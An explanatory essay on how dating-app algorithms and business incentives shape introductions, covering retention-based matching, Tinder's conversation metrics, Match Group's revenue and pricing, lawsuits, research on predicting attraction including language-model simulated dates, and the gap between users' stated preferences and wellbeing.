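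For users, the more serious flaw is that MRet counts everyone who stops logging in as a loss. Someone who deletes the app after meeting a partner gets the same label as someone who quits in disgust. Marketing researchers call the first case "positive churn". Kishimoto and colleagues cite an article with that phrase in its title, but their retention data do not separate the two cases.

This can lead the software to withhold matches from the people who would make the best use of them. In each of two hypothetical groups, half of the users stay and half give up if they get no matches. Giving each user three matches would change these outcomes as follows.

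| After three matches | Slow to pair off | Quick to pair off |
|---|---|---|
| Still on the app | 80% | 55% |
| Left with a partner | 5% | 30% |
| Gave up | 15% | 15% |
| Gain in retention | 30 points | 5 points |

The matches prevent the same amount of frustration in either group but produce six times as many couples among people who pair off quickly. MRet would still send them to the other group. This can happen without its designers wanting anyone to stay single, just as the engineers behind Nora's matchmaker never thought about men like Ben.

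No one knows how often this would matter on a real platform. Most matches do not produce a couple, and people with no matches generally want some, so many of the introductions that keep users on the platform are also ones they would welcome. MRet may well serve unpopular users better than software that only maximises the number of matches.

A company could also make the method favour one side. The version that Kishimoto and colleagues tested gives men and women equal weight, but they note that men are often the ones who pay for online dating, so a platform may care more about keeping them. It could favour men by doubling their gains in the formula. Women would then see more men whom the company was at risk of losing, and fewer whom they were likely to match with.

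### Counting conversations

Tinder used to have no shared measure of whether it was helping its users, according to its chief executive, Spencer Rascoff. *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* (Umoh, 2026) reports that soon after taking over, he asked employees what success looked like. Many had no answer, and those who did, including designers and engineers, often named the quarterly profit targets the company had promised Wall Street. A new chief executive has some reason to make the previous leadership look bad, but this is unusually direct evidence of what the people building a dating app were working towards.

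Rascoff introduced a measure called *Sparks*, which Match Group (2026) defines in its results for the fourth quarter of 2025 as the number of users in "six-way conversations". Umoh describes these as conversations in which two matched users have at least six back-and-forth exchanges. Tinder had analysed millions of messages and found that conversations of that length were more likely to lead to flirting and plans to meet.

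A second measure, *Sparks Coverage*, tracks how widely these conversations occur among Tinder's users. It was 4% higher in December 2025 than a year earlier. If it measures the share of users who have at least one such conversation, it can rise even when the number of people having them falls. Tinder had 9% fewer monthly users in Australia that December than a year earlier. If Coverage there had risen by the same 4%, about 5% fewer Australians would have had these conversations.

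In its second-quarter results, Match Group (2026) reported that both measures had been broadly stable since the first quarter. It said that by July they were "substantially higher" than a year earlier, after it had changed its recommendation algorithms, but it gave no figure. In October, Umoh reported that matches were up 14% from a year earlier and that more users were reaching the six-exchange threshold.

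Sparks is a better proxy than logins because it counts only pairs who are interested enough to keep replying. It still misses couples who swap phone numbers after four messages and includes pairs who chat for weeks but never meet. It may also become less informative as Tinder's teams try to raise it. One of their aims is to help users start better conversations. If software suggests the opening lines, more pairs may reach six exchanges even if no more of them want a date.

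Tinder also still counts logins. In August 2026, Rascoff cited "meaningful gains in metrics like DAU [daily active users] and retention" as evidence that the app was improving. In February he had told investors that technology should help people "connect and then step away". These statements are compatible if people who find a partner leave and everyone else stays longer. But retention could also rise because fewer people are finding partners.

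### What a better app costs

Match Group has also tested how putting users first affects its revenue. In 2025 it set aside $50 million, about 1.4% of that year's revenue, to try out what it called user-first features, strengthen its marketing and expand abroad, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. Tinder made a group of early product changes in Australia under the name Project Aurora.

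Match Group reported in February 2026 that Aurora showed encouraging signs for engagement and real-world outcomes, "with lower-than-expected revenue impact". The release gives no figure for that impact, but the wording suggests that the changes cost the company some money, though less than it had expected. The company described Tinder's face verification in similar terms, saying it had more than halved users' contact with suspicious accounts "with minimal impact to revenue".

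Aurora's benefits are as hard to measure from outside as its cost. In January 2025, Tinder had 12% fewer monthly users in Australia than a year earlier, and in December it had 9% fewer. The decline had slowed, but Tinder's user trends were also improving elsewhere by the end of the year, so some of the improvement might have happened without Aurora.

A change that lowers revenue this quarter could pay for itself later if happier users stay longer or tell their friends. Match Group's results do not show this yet. The table below compares Match Group's figures for the third quarter of 2025 with those in StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026).

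| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $914 million | $891 million | −2.5% |
| Paying users | 14.5 million | 13.8 million | −5% |
| Monthly revenue per paying user | $20.58 | $21.19 | +3% |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $301 million | $345 million | +14% |

Adjusted EBITDA measures profit before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and a few other items. Its rise is misleading here because a $61 million legal settlement reduced the 2025 figure. Without that settlement and some restructuring costs, adjusted EBITDA for the third quarter of 2025 would have been $364 million, which is higher than the figure a year later.

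Fewer people are paying, and each pays more. The company may be exploiting its remaining customers, or some of those who left may have found partners. The figures fit both explanations because a count of paying users, like MRet's retention data, does not record why anyone left. The figures also cover all of Match Group's apps, while Sparks covers only Tinder. At Tinder alone, Umoh reports, revenue fell 1% and paying users fell 5% in the second quarter of 2026, so the app's better conversations had not yet brought in more money.

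Managers at Match Group have a personal stake in this trade-off. In its February and August 2026 results, the company says that adjusted EBITDA and free cash flow are among the main measures on which it bases its budget and its managers' pay. So a manager who approves a change that improves conversations but lowers that year's profit may earn less.

Share-based pay could instead reward staff for making good matches, since a share price partly reflects what investors expect over many years. It would do so only if investors believed that good matches are profitable in the long run. Match Group recorded $150 million of share-based pay for product development in 2025.

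### Charging for access to people

About 98% of Match Group's revenue in 2025 came directly from users, so advertising gives it little reason to prolong anyone's search. Most complaints concern the subscriptions and extras it sells, and Groundwork Collaborative's *Swipe Right to Pay* (2026) collects many of these complaints. Groundwork is an American advocacy group that wants much stricter rules for dating apps, and its descriptions of features and prices are more reliable than its claims about why companies chose them.

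Hinge puts some profiles in a separate feed called Standouts, where users can contact people only by sending a "rose". Everyone gets one free rose a week, which expires if unused, and can buy three more for $9.99. Users on social media call the feed "Rose Jail". Groundwork Collaborative alleges that Hinge, whose slogan is "designed to be deleted", makes the people a user is most likely to want harder to contact in order to sell roses.

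Someone like Alex cannot answer 500 people, so a dating company has an innocent reason to limit how many can contact a popular user. A rose also shows its recipient that the sender chose them over others that week. But the free weekly rose already serves both purposes. Selling extra roses weakens the limit for people who can afford them, and the company earns more from these sales when the profiles that require a rose are more desirable.

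Payment affects who meets whom in other ways too. Many users have reported that Hinge now charges for filters that used to be free, including those for religion, politics and wanting children. Without these filters, someone set on having children may go on several dates before learning that the other person doesn't want any. Tinder users can send a "super like" to signal special interest. Every user once got a free one each day, but people who don't subscribe now get one a month and pay between $1.50 and $3.33 for each extra one.

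A more serious accusation is that companies secretly hide some users' profiles while still taking their money, a practice known as shadowbanning. Groundwork Collaborative describes users who suddenly got far fewer matches, and critics who believe companies do this to make paid features look more attractive. The companies deny it. A sudden drop in matches could also come from new competition nearby or a change to the ranking method, and users cannot tell from the app which cause is responsible.

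### Charging people different prices

The evidence for personalised pricing is much stronger, because researchers can compare what different people pay. When Tinder introduced its first subscription in 2015, it openly charged $9.99 a month to users under 30 and $19.99 to everyone else. Later differences were harder to see. In 2020 the consumer group Choice found that Tinder offered Australians the same subscription at prices ranging from $6.99 a month for queer women under 30 to $34.37 for straight men over 50 in cities.

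Mozilla and Consumers International compared prices in six countries in 2022. On average, people aged 30 to 49 paid 65.3% more than people aged 18 to 29. Prices in the United States ranged from $4.99 to $26.99. According to Groundwork Collaborative, Tinder has acknowledged using "a number of factors" to set prices but has refused to name them.

In November 2025, Match Group announced that it had settled *Candelore v. Tinder*, a ten-year-old case about what it called Tinder's "former age-based pricing practices".

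A higher price does not in itself make anyone's introductions worse. In Gieselmann's model, charging people different prices can even remove the reason to delay matches. But the model's prices depend on how desirable people are and how much they value a partner, while the studies found prices that vary with age, sex and sexual orientation. There is no evidence that people who pay Tinder more get faster or better matches in return.

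Voice interviews could make personalised pricing more precise. After a half-hour conversation about someone's past relationships, an AI matchmaker could probably estimate how badly they want a new one, and so how much they would pay. Known and Amata charge flat fees per date, so neither appears to be doing this.

### What the lawsuits claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Match Group in 2019 over its dating site Match.com. It alleged that the site used fraudulent profiles to persuade people to subscribe and then made it difficult to cancel. According to the complaint, more than half of the messages and likes that free users received between 2013 and 2016 came from accounts that Match had already flagged as fraudulent. Groundwork Collaborative reports that the company settled for $14 million in August 2025. That is about a day and a half of its revenue. The settlement does not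 establish that the allegations were true.

The FTC's allegations about fake profiles illustrate how badly a proxy measure can fail, although they concern selling subscriptions rather than choosing introductions. A message from an attractive stranger may persuade someone to subscribe whether or not the stranger exists, so a company that counts only new subscriptions has no financial reason to remove fake profiles promptly.

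A class action that the Clarkson Law Firm filed against Match Group in February 2024 alleges that the company designed its apps to be addictive and to keep users in a "perpetual pay-to-play loop". Users can see some of the practices in the complaint, such as notifications, daily swipe limits and varying prices. The plaintiffs also allege that the algorithms hide good matches so that people will pay for upgrades.

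Match Group says it is working to help its users. In its February 2026 results, Rascoff said that "our focus on user outcomes is driving meaningful progress across the portfolio". This was a general statement to investors, not a reply to the lawsuit. Project Aurora's revenue cost suggests that helping users can lose the company money in the short run. But a company determined to keep its users single would be unlikely to accept less revenue in order to improve an app.

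Users cannot tell from an app's visible features whether its algorithm hides good matches. A swipe limit shows that the company wants to sell unlimited swipes, but it doesn't show whether the company has removed suitable people from the free ones. The best evidence would be the company's own experiments. If it had compared two ranking methods, found that one led to fewer good conversations and more upgrades, and adopted that one, its records would show both results and the decision.

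## How well can software predict who will get on?

Even a matchmaker designed only to find Nora a good relationship would have to predict which man she could have one with. In the invented table, her chance was 7% with Idris and 15% with Tomas. Psychologists have tried for decades to make such predictions from what people say about themselves. They have had some success predicting who will be popular, but almost none predicting which strangers will like each other.

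### Three parts of attraction

Suppose Nora goes speed dating and rates each man from 1 to 9. The average rating at the event is 5. Nora is choosy, and her ratings average 4.2. Tomas is not very popular, and the women he meets give him 4.6 on average. From her choosiness and his popularity alone, we would expect her to give him 5 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 3.8, but she gives him a 7.

The extra 3.2 points are specific to the pair. In general,

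rating = event average + rater's general liking for people + popularity of the person rated + pair-specific liking.

Psychologists call the last three terms the *actor effect*, the *partner effect* and the *relationship effect*. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picky woman who is attracted to a man most people don't find especially attractive, perhaps because they both love Akira Kurosawa's films.

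Popularity is useful for a matchmaker to know, but ranking candidates by it gives every user the same list, so 500 people end up writing to Alex. To decide whether Tomas should meet Nora or Lena, the software has to predict pair-specific liking.

### What questionnaires can predict

*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested whether questionnaires could predict each part. It used data from speed-dating events for 163 students in 2005 and 187 in 2007. A week or two beforehand, the students spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, their values, how attractive they thought they were and what they wanted in a partner. Each then had about 12 four-minute dates with students of the opposite sex. After every date, they rated how much they liked the other person, how attracted they felt and how likely they were to say yes.

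The researchers analysed the answers with a *random forest*. This method builds thousands of decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and averages their results. It tests each tree on cases that were not used to build it. The method can find combinations of traits nobody thought to look for, such as people with low self-esteem being especially drawn to extraverts.

| Part of attraction | Share of the variation in ratings | How much of that part the questionnaires predicted |
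|---|---|---|
| General liking for people | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| Popularity | 23–26% | 18–27% |
| Pair-specific liking | 31–36% | −5% to 1% |
| Measurement error | 27–32% | |

A negative figure means that the model did worse than guessing the average for every pair. Pair-specific liking was the largest part of attraction, and the model could not predict it from the questionnaires. Multiplying the two columns for each event series suggests that the questionnaires accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in ratings, all of it in the other two parts of attraction.

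People knew roughly how popular they were. Those who rated themselves as attractive and desirable got higher ratings from their dates.

Joel and colleagues also built models from the 2005 data and used them to predict the 2007 ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.19 for general liking and 0.26 for popularity. For pair-specific liking it was −0.06 among men and 0.02 among women.

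The researchers checked in two ways whether the method itself was at fault. First, they gave it the impressions that students recorded straight after each date, and it predicted 16–29% of pair-specific liking, mostly from whether people had felt chemistry. Asking about chemistry is close to asking whether they liked the person, so this result is more useful as a check on the method than as a finding. Second, they created artificial data in which certain kinds of people liked certain other kinds, and the method found those patterns.

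The result may not hold for everyone on a dating app. The participants were all undergraduates, with an average age under 20. Across a wider population, age alone would predict some pair-specific liking, since most 20-year-olds would rather date each other than a 40-year-old. Religion and class might also help predict it. Ordinary filters may therefore provide much of the benefit of matching. Dating apps also have photos and a record of whom each user has liked before, which the questionnaires lacked.

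### What people learn by meeting

The students learned something from four minutes together that they had not learned from half an hour of questions. Baxter and colleagues looked at whether such first impressions lasted. They combined three speed-dating studies, which included students, other adults and people of various sexual orientations, and followed what happened between matched daters over the next days and weeks.

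The table gives *odds ratios*. A ratio of 1 means an impression was unrelated to what happened later, and a higher ratio means the outcome was more likely after a better impression.

| Impression after the speed date | Person made contact | Pair met up or corresponded | Person was interested later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date's popularity | 1.92 | 1.15 | 2.45 |
| Person's general liking for dates | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
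| Person's specific liking for this date | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| This date's specific liking for the person | 1.08 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Popularity best predicted whom people contacted and whom they were still interested in. Whether a pair met up or kept in touch depended more on how much each person liked the other in particular, with both people's liking mattering about equally. A matchmaker that ranks people by popularity may therefore predict many first messages correctly but predict second dates poorly.

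These results suggest that a matchmaker could learn more from a few short meetings or video calls than from a longer interview. Known, by contrast, holds a half-hour interview before a single date.

But people's traits might matter more when they have longer than four minutes to get to know each other. *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2022) followed 208 single first-year students for seven months. The students answered questions about 159 traits, preferences and other characteristics. Every three weeks they named the two people they most wanted a relationship with, and they kept reporting on everyone they had already named. In all, they named 1,065 potential partners and dated 112 of them.

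The researchers again used random forests, this time to test whether certain kinds of students became more interested in people they saw as having certain qualities. They found only modest evidence of this, and no evidence that students were more interested in people who matched their stated ideals. Interest was higher when students found someone attractive and exciting, wanted to be near them and thought the interest was mutual. People form most of these impressions after they meet, so a matchmaker choosing between strangers doesn't have them.

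The study could not compare two people's personalities directly, because the potential partners did not fill in questionnaires. The students also chose whom to report on, so the data leave out anyone they would never have considered. This probably makes differences in fit look smaller than they are.

Similarity is the usual reason for thinking that two strangers will get on. *A Critical Review of the Literature* (Devenport, Davis-McCabe and Winter, 2023) cites a meta-analysis which concluded that attraction depends on how similar people think they are, not on how similar they actually are. If so, a matchmaker that tells two people what they have in common could make its prediction come true.

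### Predicting how a relationship will go

Initial attraction matters to Nora mainly because a relationship can't start without it. Most research on how relationships turn out begins with existing couples.

*Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) is the largest such project and pooled 43 datasets on 11,196 couples. Researchers had questioned both partners and followed them for 14 months on average. People's views of their own relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was and how often they fought, predicted 45% of the variation in how satisfied they were at the time and up to 18% of the variation at the end of the study.

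A matchmaker can't ask two people how they see their relationship, because it doesn't exist yet. It can only ask about their traits and circumstances. A person's own traits and circumstances predicted 19% of the variation in their satisfaction at the start, and their partner's predicted 5%. Using both predicted 21%, which the researchers regard as no real improvement on using the person's own. Satisfaction with life, anxiety about close relationships and depression were among the best predictors.

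So the traits a matchmaker can ask about predict whether Nora will be happy in a relationship better than they predict which partner would suit her. This creates another alignment problem. If a company told its software to produce as many satisfied couples as possible, the software might favour cheerful, secure people who would be content with almost anyone. Its results would improve even if it got no better at pairing people, and users prone to depression might get fewer introductions.

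Nothing in the data predicted more than 5% of the variation in whether satisfaction rose or fell over time.

Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe (2019), in *Machine learning meets partner matching*, gave 192 Germans in relationships up to 1,001 questions about their personality and assessed their relationships four years later, by which time 55 of them had broken up. Using the answers, their model predicted 37% of the variation in overall relationship quality. But once the model included a person's own personality, adding the partner's personality or how similar the two were did not improve the prediction.

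The 37% comes from a small sample. Most of the questions were about behaviour in close relationships, and people answered them while in one, so the answers may partly describe the relationship they were meant to predict. Großmann and colleagues also cite much larger national samples of married couples in Australia, Britain and Germany. In those samples, people's own personality explained about 6% of the variation in satisfaction, their partner's explained 1–3% and the couple's similarity explained less than 0.5%.

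All these couples had already chosen each other. Most pairs who would have bored or infuriated each other never became couples, so fit could matter more among strangers than it appears to here. To find out, researchers would have to question single people, introduce them and follow those who stayed together. In 2017, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel knew of no study that had done this.

### Simulated dates

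Language models offer another approach. Instead of comparing two people's answers, software can play both people and see how a date between them goes.

Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, tried to predict compatibility from 8,378 records of four-minute speed dates from 2002 to 2004. A language model turned each person's age, interests, self-ratings and preferences into a character description of 300 to 500 words. A second model acted out a conversation between two characters, giving each one thoughts that the other couldn't see. Finally, a model in the role of a relationship psychologist read the conversation and rated the pair's compatibility from 0 to 10.

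The main measure of success is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair who matched in real life than to a randomly chosen pair who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

The simulated dates scored 0.60. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no simulation, scored 0.61 using the same kind of information. A simple measure of similarity scored 0.54.

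Shang and colleagues write that their method beats these alternatives. On another measure, the F1 score, its lead is narrow, at 0.67 to 0.66 for logistic regression. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that were real with the share of real matches that the method found. A poor method can still get a high F1 score. For example, if half the pairs in a test matched, predicting a match every time would also score 0.67.

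Even the 0.60 may have little to do with compatibility. Popular people match more often whoever they meet, so software that measured only popularity would also score above 0.5.

The paper includes a proof that the predictions become exact as the simulated people behave more like the real ones. The proof assumes that a few critical moments decide a relationship's outcome and that people react to them consistently. The hard part is building the simulated people. A model can add what it has learned about people in general, but if Nora's profile doesn't show that she can't stand being interrupted, her simulated double may enjoy a date that she would hate.

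*RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens to couples later on. The program puts two characters through a series of difficult moments, such as a job offer in another city or an argument about whether to be exclusive. A "Scene Master" model describes each situation and offers one partner three or four possible actions. After every scene, the program estimates how committed the couple are.

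The researchers tested it on 101 real couples, using data from the start of a two-year study. A language model that read only the character descriptions correctly predicted whether a couple would still be together two years later for 48.5% of couples, no better than tossing a coin. When it also read the simulated scenes, it was right for 64.4%, or 65 couples.

This is an improvement on the descriptions alone, but 64.4% is hard to judge because the paper does not report how many of the couples stayed together. If at least 65 did, predicting that every couple would last would have been at least as accurate.

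The descriptions also drew on what partners said about each other, including how each behaved in arguments. A matchmaker has no such reports about two strangers. Yue and colleagues say that RELATE-Sim is not a matchmaking algorithm, but they imagine a future platform on which a user's character would try out relationships with many potential partners.

### Agreeing with human judges

Language models do much better at the different task of rating people as other people would. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, had 14 models and 198 people rate how likeable and easy to get on with the people in six invented profiles seemed. The correlation between the models' average ratings and the human averages was 0.98. The models rated the attractive characters higher than people did, and the unattractive ones lower.

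A model can predict average ratings with a correlation of 0.98 and still be unable to match individuals, because averaging removes the differences in taste that a matchmaker most needs to know. Suppose one woman rates Ben 7 and Tomas 3, and another rates Ben 3 and Tomas 7. Both men average 5. A model that gives each man a 5 matches the averages perfectly but doesn't predict which man either woman would prefer.

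In the speed-dating equation, averaging over many raters leaves little except popularity. Agreement between individual human raters in this study was only about 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the characters ranged from warm and considerate to entitled and aggressive. People probably agree less about real candidates, because few of them describe themselves as aggressive.

The ratings were also of written characters whom nobody would meet. Someone can like a profile and still have nothing to say to its owner in person.

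Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, took an earlier statistical analysis of what Chinese men and women look for in a partner, wrote its findings into models' instructions and had the models rank invented candidates. They then checked the rankings against the same analysis. The rankings matched it more closely when the instructions led the models through the preferences step by step. This shows that the models can apply a given set of preferences, but the rankings would have matched the analysis equally well if it had been wrong about Chinese daters.

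The researchers then simulated a marriage market of 50 men and 50 women. Each simulated person met a few candidates at a time and learned from rejections who was likely to accept. The resulting couples scored slightly higher on average (56.01) than those produced by the Gale–Shapley algorithm (54.87), a classic method that works from everyone's complete list of preferences. The scores are the language models' estimates of how much the simulated people liked their partners, so we can't tell from them whether real couples would be happier.

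### What better models and longer interviews might change

Shang and colleagues used two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Mistral-Nemo, which were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Yue and colleagues used a mid-sized model to run their scenes. How much a stronger model would help depends on why the questionnaires failed to predict pair-specific liking, and Joel, Eastwick and Finkel suggest several possible reasons.

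Researchers may not have asked about the right things. If so, an interview could help, because an AI voice can follow up a surprising answer and people may mention things that no questionnaire covers. Known also records how people speak. A stronger model would probably learn more from these conversations.

Another possibility is that pair-specific liking comes from many small effects, each too weak to detect in a few hundred people. Geneticists needed very large samples to solve a similar problem, and dating companies could collect such samples. The two speed-dating series included about 2,050 dates, roughly as many as Amata says it arranges in a month. But each student met about 12 people, so the researchers could separate pair-specific liking from popularity. That is much harder when each person has been on only one or two dates.

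The last possibility is that much of pair-specific liking does not exist until two people meet. It may depend on a joke that happens to work, or on how they respond to each other's movements. Chang, Kragness and colleagues (2020) report that body sway predicts romantic interest in speed dating. An interview records how Nora talks to software, which may be a poor guide to how she and Tomas would talk to each other. If this explanation is right, even a perfect model with a ten-hour interview would predict little, and a matchmaker would do better to arrange more short meetings.

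Weak predictions can still be useful when there are many candidates. Suppose an interview gives each candidate a compatibility score that correlates at 0.1 with Nora's pair-specific liking. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest scorer among 100 candidates will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Nora's expected pair-specific liking for him is then 0.1 × 2.5, or 0.25 standard deviations above average. In the speed-dating data, that would be about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. A gain of a full point would require a correlation of about 0.35.

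To show that software can predict who will get on, researchers would have to record its predictions before two people meet and compare them with what each thinks of the other afterwards. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those based only on how popular and how choosy each person is, and they would have to be tested on people whose data was not used to build the model. If the same model became more accurate when given longer interviews, that would suggest the questionnaires had left out useful information. If accuracy stayed near zero despite better models, longer interviews and much larger samples, it would be much more plausible that attraction arises in the meeting itself.

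Software that predicts first impressions well may not predict how a relationship will be going a year later. Yue and colleagues propose to collect interviews and memories from couples who are already dating. That could improve forecasts of which couples will last, but it would not test whether software can choose well among strangers.

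## What if what people ask for is not what is good for them?

Even if the software could predict exactly how Nora would get on with Ben, Idris and Tomas, the company would still have to decide whether to base its introductions on her list, her past choices or some idea of what makes a life go well.

### Four versions of a user's interest

Nora's *stated preferences* are what she tells the matchmaker she wants, such as a tall man who doesn't smoke and likes climbing. Her *revealed preferences* are what her choices suggest she wants. If she has mostly replied to charming men who never mention climbing, software that learns from her replies will find her more of them, perhaps including Ben.

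Her *reflective preferences* are the ones she would hold if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think about them. She might notice that height had never affected how happy she was with anyone, and drop it from the list. She might also keep the rule about smoking because her father died of lung cancer, and so turn Tomas down no matter how well they would get on.

A person's *wellbeing* is how well her life goes for her. On some accounts, even a well-informed person can want things that make her life worse, so wellbeing can differ from all three kinds of preference.

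A matchmaker can record Nora's answers and clicks, but it can only estimate what she would want on reflection or how her life would go, and it has to base those estimates largely on the same data.

### What wellbeing might be

Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into three groups. On a *pleasure-based* account, Nora's life goes well to the extent that it feels good to her. A matchmaker that followed it would look for the partner who would make her feel best over the years, and leave her single if she would feel just as good alone.

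On a *desire-based* account, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Many versions count only the desires she would have if she were well informed, so wellbeing is almost the same as satisfying her reflective preferences. On an *objective-list* account, some things, such as love, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

Suppose Nora's husband has an affair for thirty years and she never finds out. If the affair never changes how she feels, a pleasure-based account implies that it did her no harm. A desire-based account implies that it did, because she wanted a faithful husband. An objective-list account can also count it as a harm, because a marriage based on deceit lacks some of what makes love valuable.

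The accounts also differ about people who are happily single. A company that put romantic love on its objective list could keep pushing introductions on someone who didn't want any, and would earn money by doing so. But all three accounts normally count a cruel partner as bad for Nora, so a matchmaker can avoid many of the worst introductions without choosing between the accounts.

### Do people like partners who fit their ideals?

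In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. Participants rated their current partner on the same traits or, if single, the person they most wanted a relationship with. They also answered questions about their romantic feelings for that person.

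Ideals seemed to predict these feelings well, but most people want someone loyal, honest and supportive, so their lists look much alike. The researchers therefore separated what was distinctive about each person's ideals from what nearly everyone wants.

| What the researchers compared with the partner's traits | Effect on romantic feelings |
|---|---|
| The person's own ideals | 0.37 |
| The average ideals of everyone in the study | 0.37 |
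| What was distinctive about the person's ideals | 0.19 |
| The same, after allowing for fit with the average ideals | 0.11 |

When a partner fit the average ideals one standard deviation better, the person's feelings were 0.37 standard deviations warmer. The average list would have predicted Nora's feelings about as well as her own list.

Filters work on one trait at a time, and the effects for single traits were smaller still. On average, people felt 0.27 standard deviations warmer towards a partner who seemed one standard deviation higher on a trait. Among people whose desire for that trait was one standard deviation above average, the figure rose only to about 0.31. Religion was the main exception, with an increase of 0.13 instead of 0.04. A matchmaker therefore has more reason to trust a request for a religious partner than one for a considerate partner, since nearly everybody likes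 considerate people.

Even these figures probably overstate how much the lists matter, because participants described their own partners, and people in love may see the qualities they were hoping for. Eastwick and colleagues expect the effects to shrink if partners describe themselves instead. They estimate that distinctive ideals might explain 2–4% of pair-specific liking.

A second sample, of 1,585 Americans, is closer to a matchmaker's situation because people gave their ideals about three and a half months before they rated anyone. Among the 189 who had started a new relationship in the meantime, distinctive ideals predicted feelings for the new partner with an effect of 0.24. Among the 687 who were still single, the effect on feelings for the person they most wanted was 0.01. Rejections may have changed what the single participants were looking for, and these participants may also have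 needed a recent reminder of their ideals to see them in someone they fancied.

The main study also compared how highly people rated each trait with how closely that trait was linked to their feelings.

| Trait | Rank by what people said, out of 35 | Rank by link with feelings |
|---|---|---|
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Attractive | 16 | 8 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
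| Confident | 17 | 26 |

Men said they cared more about looks than women did, and women said they cared more about earning potential. But the other person's looks and earning potential were each linked to romantic feelings almost equally strongly in men and women.

*Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, a study of Chinese university students, suggests that one reason for such gaps is that shared values and responsibility are easy to name in advance, while physical attraction may depend on a particular person's voice, manner and conversation. Some of the gap may also result from love itself, since being in love could make someone smell better.

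Given these results, a matchmaker has reason to treat Nora's list as a rough guide. They don't show that following the list would harm her, because the study measured how people felt about a partner, not how their lives went.

### When a longer visit is a worse one

If people's words are a poor guide, a company might rely on their behaviour instead. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even for a company that only wants to make its users happy. It compares such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest absent-mindedly finishes it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

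Users in their model have two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The planning self thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self makes the user continue. Otherwise, the planning self decides whether to continue. There is a probability *q* after each item that the planning self still wants more, and once it has had enough, further items only waste time.

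On a dating app, the items would be profiles. The planning self wants to see 1/(1 − *q*) of them on average, and the impulsive self then adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more. If each wanted profile is worth *v* to the user and looking at any profile costs *W* in time, a session is worth

*v*/(1 − *q*) − *W* × [1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)].

The table shows some invented cases in which *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Profiles viewed | Profiles wanted | Value of the session |
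|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| More worthwhile | 0.50 | 0.95 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29 | 10 | −9 |

The worthwhile feed and the first compulsive feed both nearly double the length of a session, so they would look like similar successes in a company's records. But the worthwhile feed doubles the value of the session, while the compulsive one removes almost all of it.

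With the last feed, a session would do the user more harm than good, so the planning self would stop opening the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The company would see the user's sessions get steadily longer and then stop.

A service that proposes one person a week gives people fewer chances to act on impulse, but it can still mistake impulse for preference when choosing whom to propose. If Nora replies late at night to men she wouldn't choose in the morning, software that learns from her replies will find her more of those men. The company could ask her the next day whether she was glad of the conversation. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even small amounts of data beyond ordinary behaviour can help a platform distinguish impulsive engagement from the kind people value on reflection.

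The model assumes that the planning self is right, but some people plan too strictly. Someone who has decided not to date until her next promotion might reply to a stranger on impulse and still be glad years later.

### Does using dating apps make people unhappy?

If dating apps harm the people who use them, a user who asks for more introductions might be better off with fewer. *Dating apps and their relationship with body image, mental health and wellbeing* (Bowman, Drummond and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of such harms. Of the 22 that looked at body image, 19 found it was worse among people who used the apps or used them more, according to PsyPost's *Are dating apps affecting your body image?* Only 14 of the 29 studies of mental health and wellbeing found negative links. *The Mental Health and Well-Being Outcomes of Swiping-Based Dating App Use*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies with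 21,263 participants, reports small-to-moderate associations between app use and these outcomes.

These studies can't show much about cause and effect. Lonely people have more reason to download a dating app, so they would be more common among its users even if the app did nothing to their mood. *Problematic Online Dating*, another review, covers 29 correlational surveys and three experiments. All 32 studies measured app use only once.

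*Burnt out and still single* (2026) followed dating app users over time and found that they became more emotionally exhausted and felt less effective at dating. Both problems were worse among people who were depressed, anxious or lonely, so the apps may be hardest on users who already find it difficult to start a relationship.

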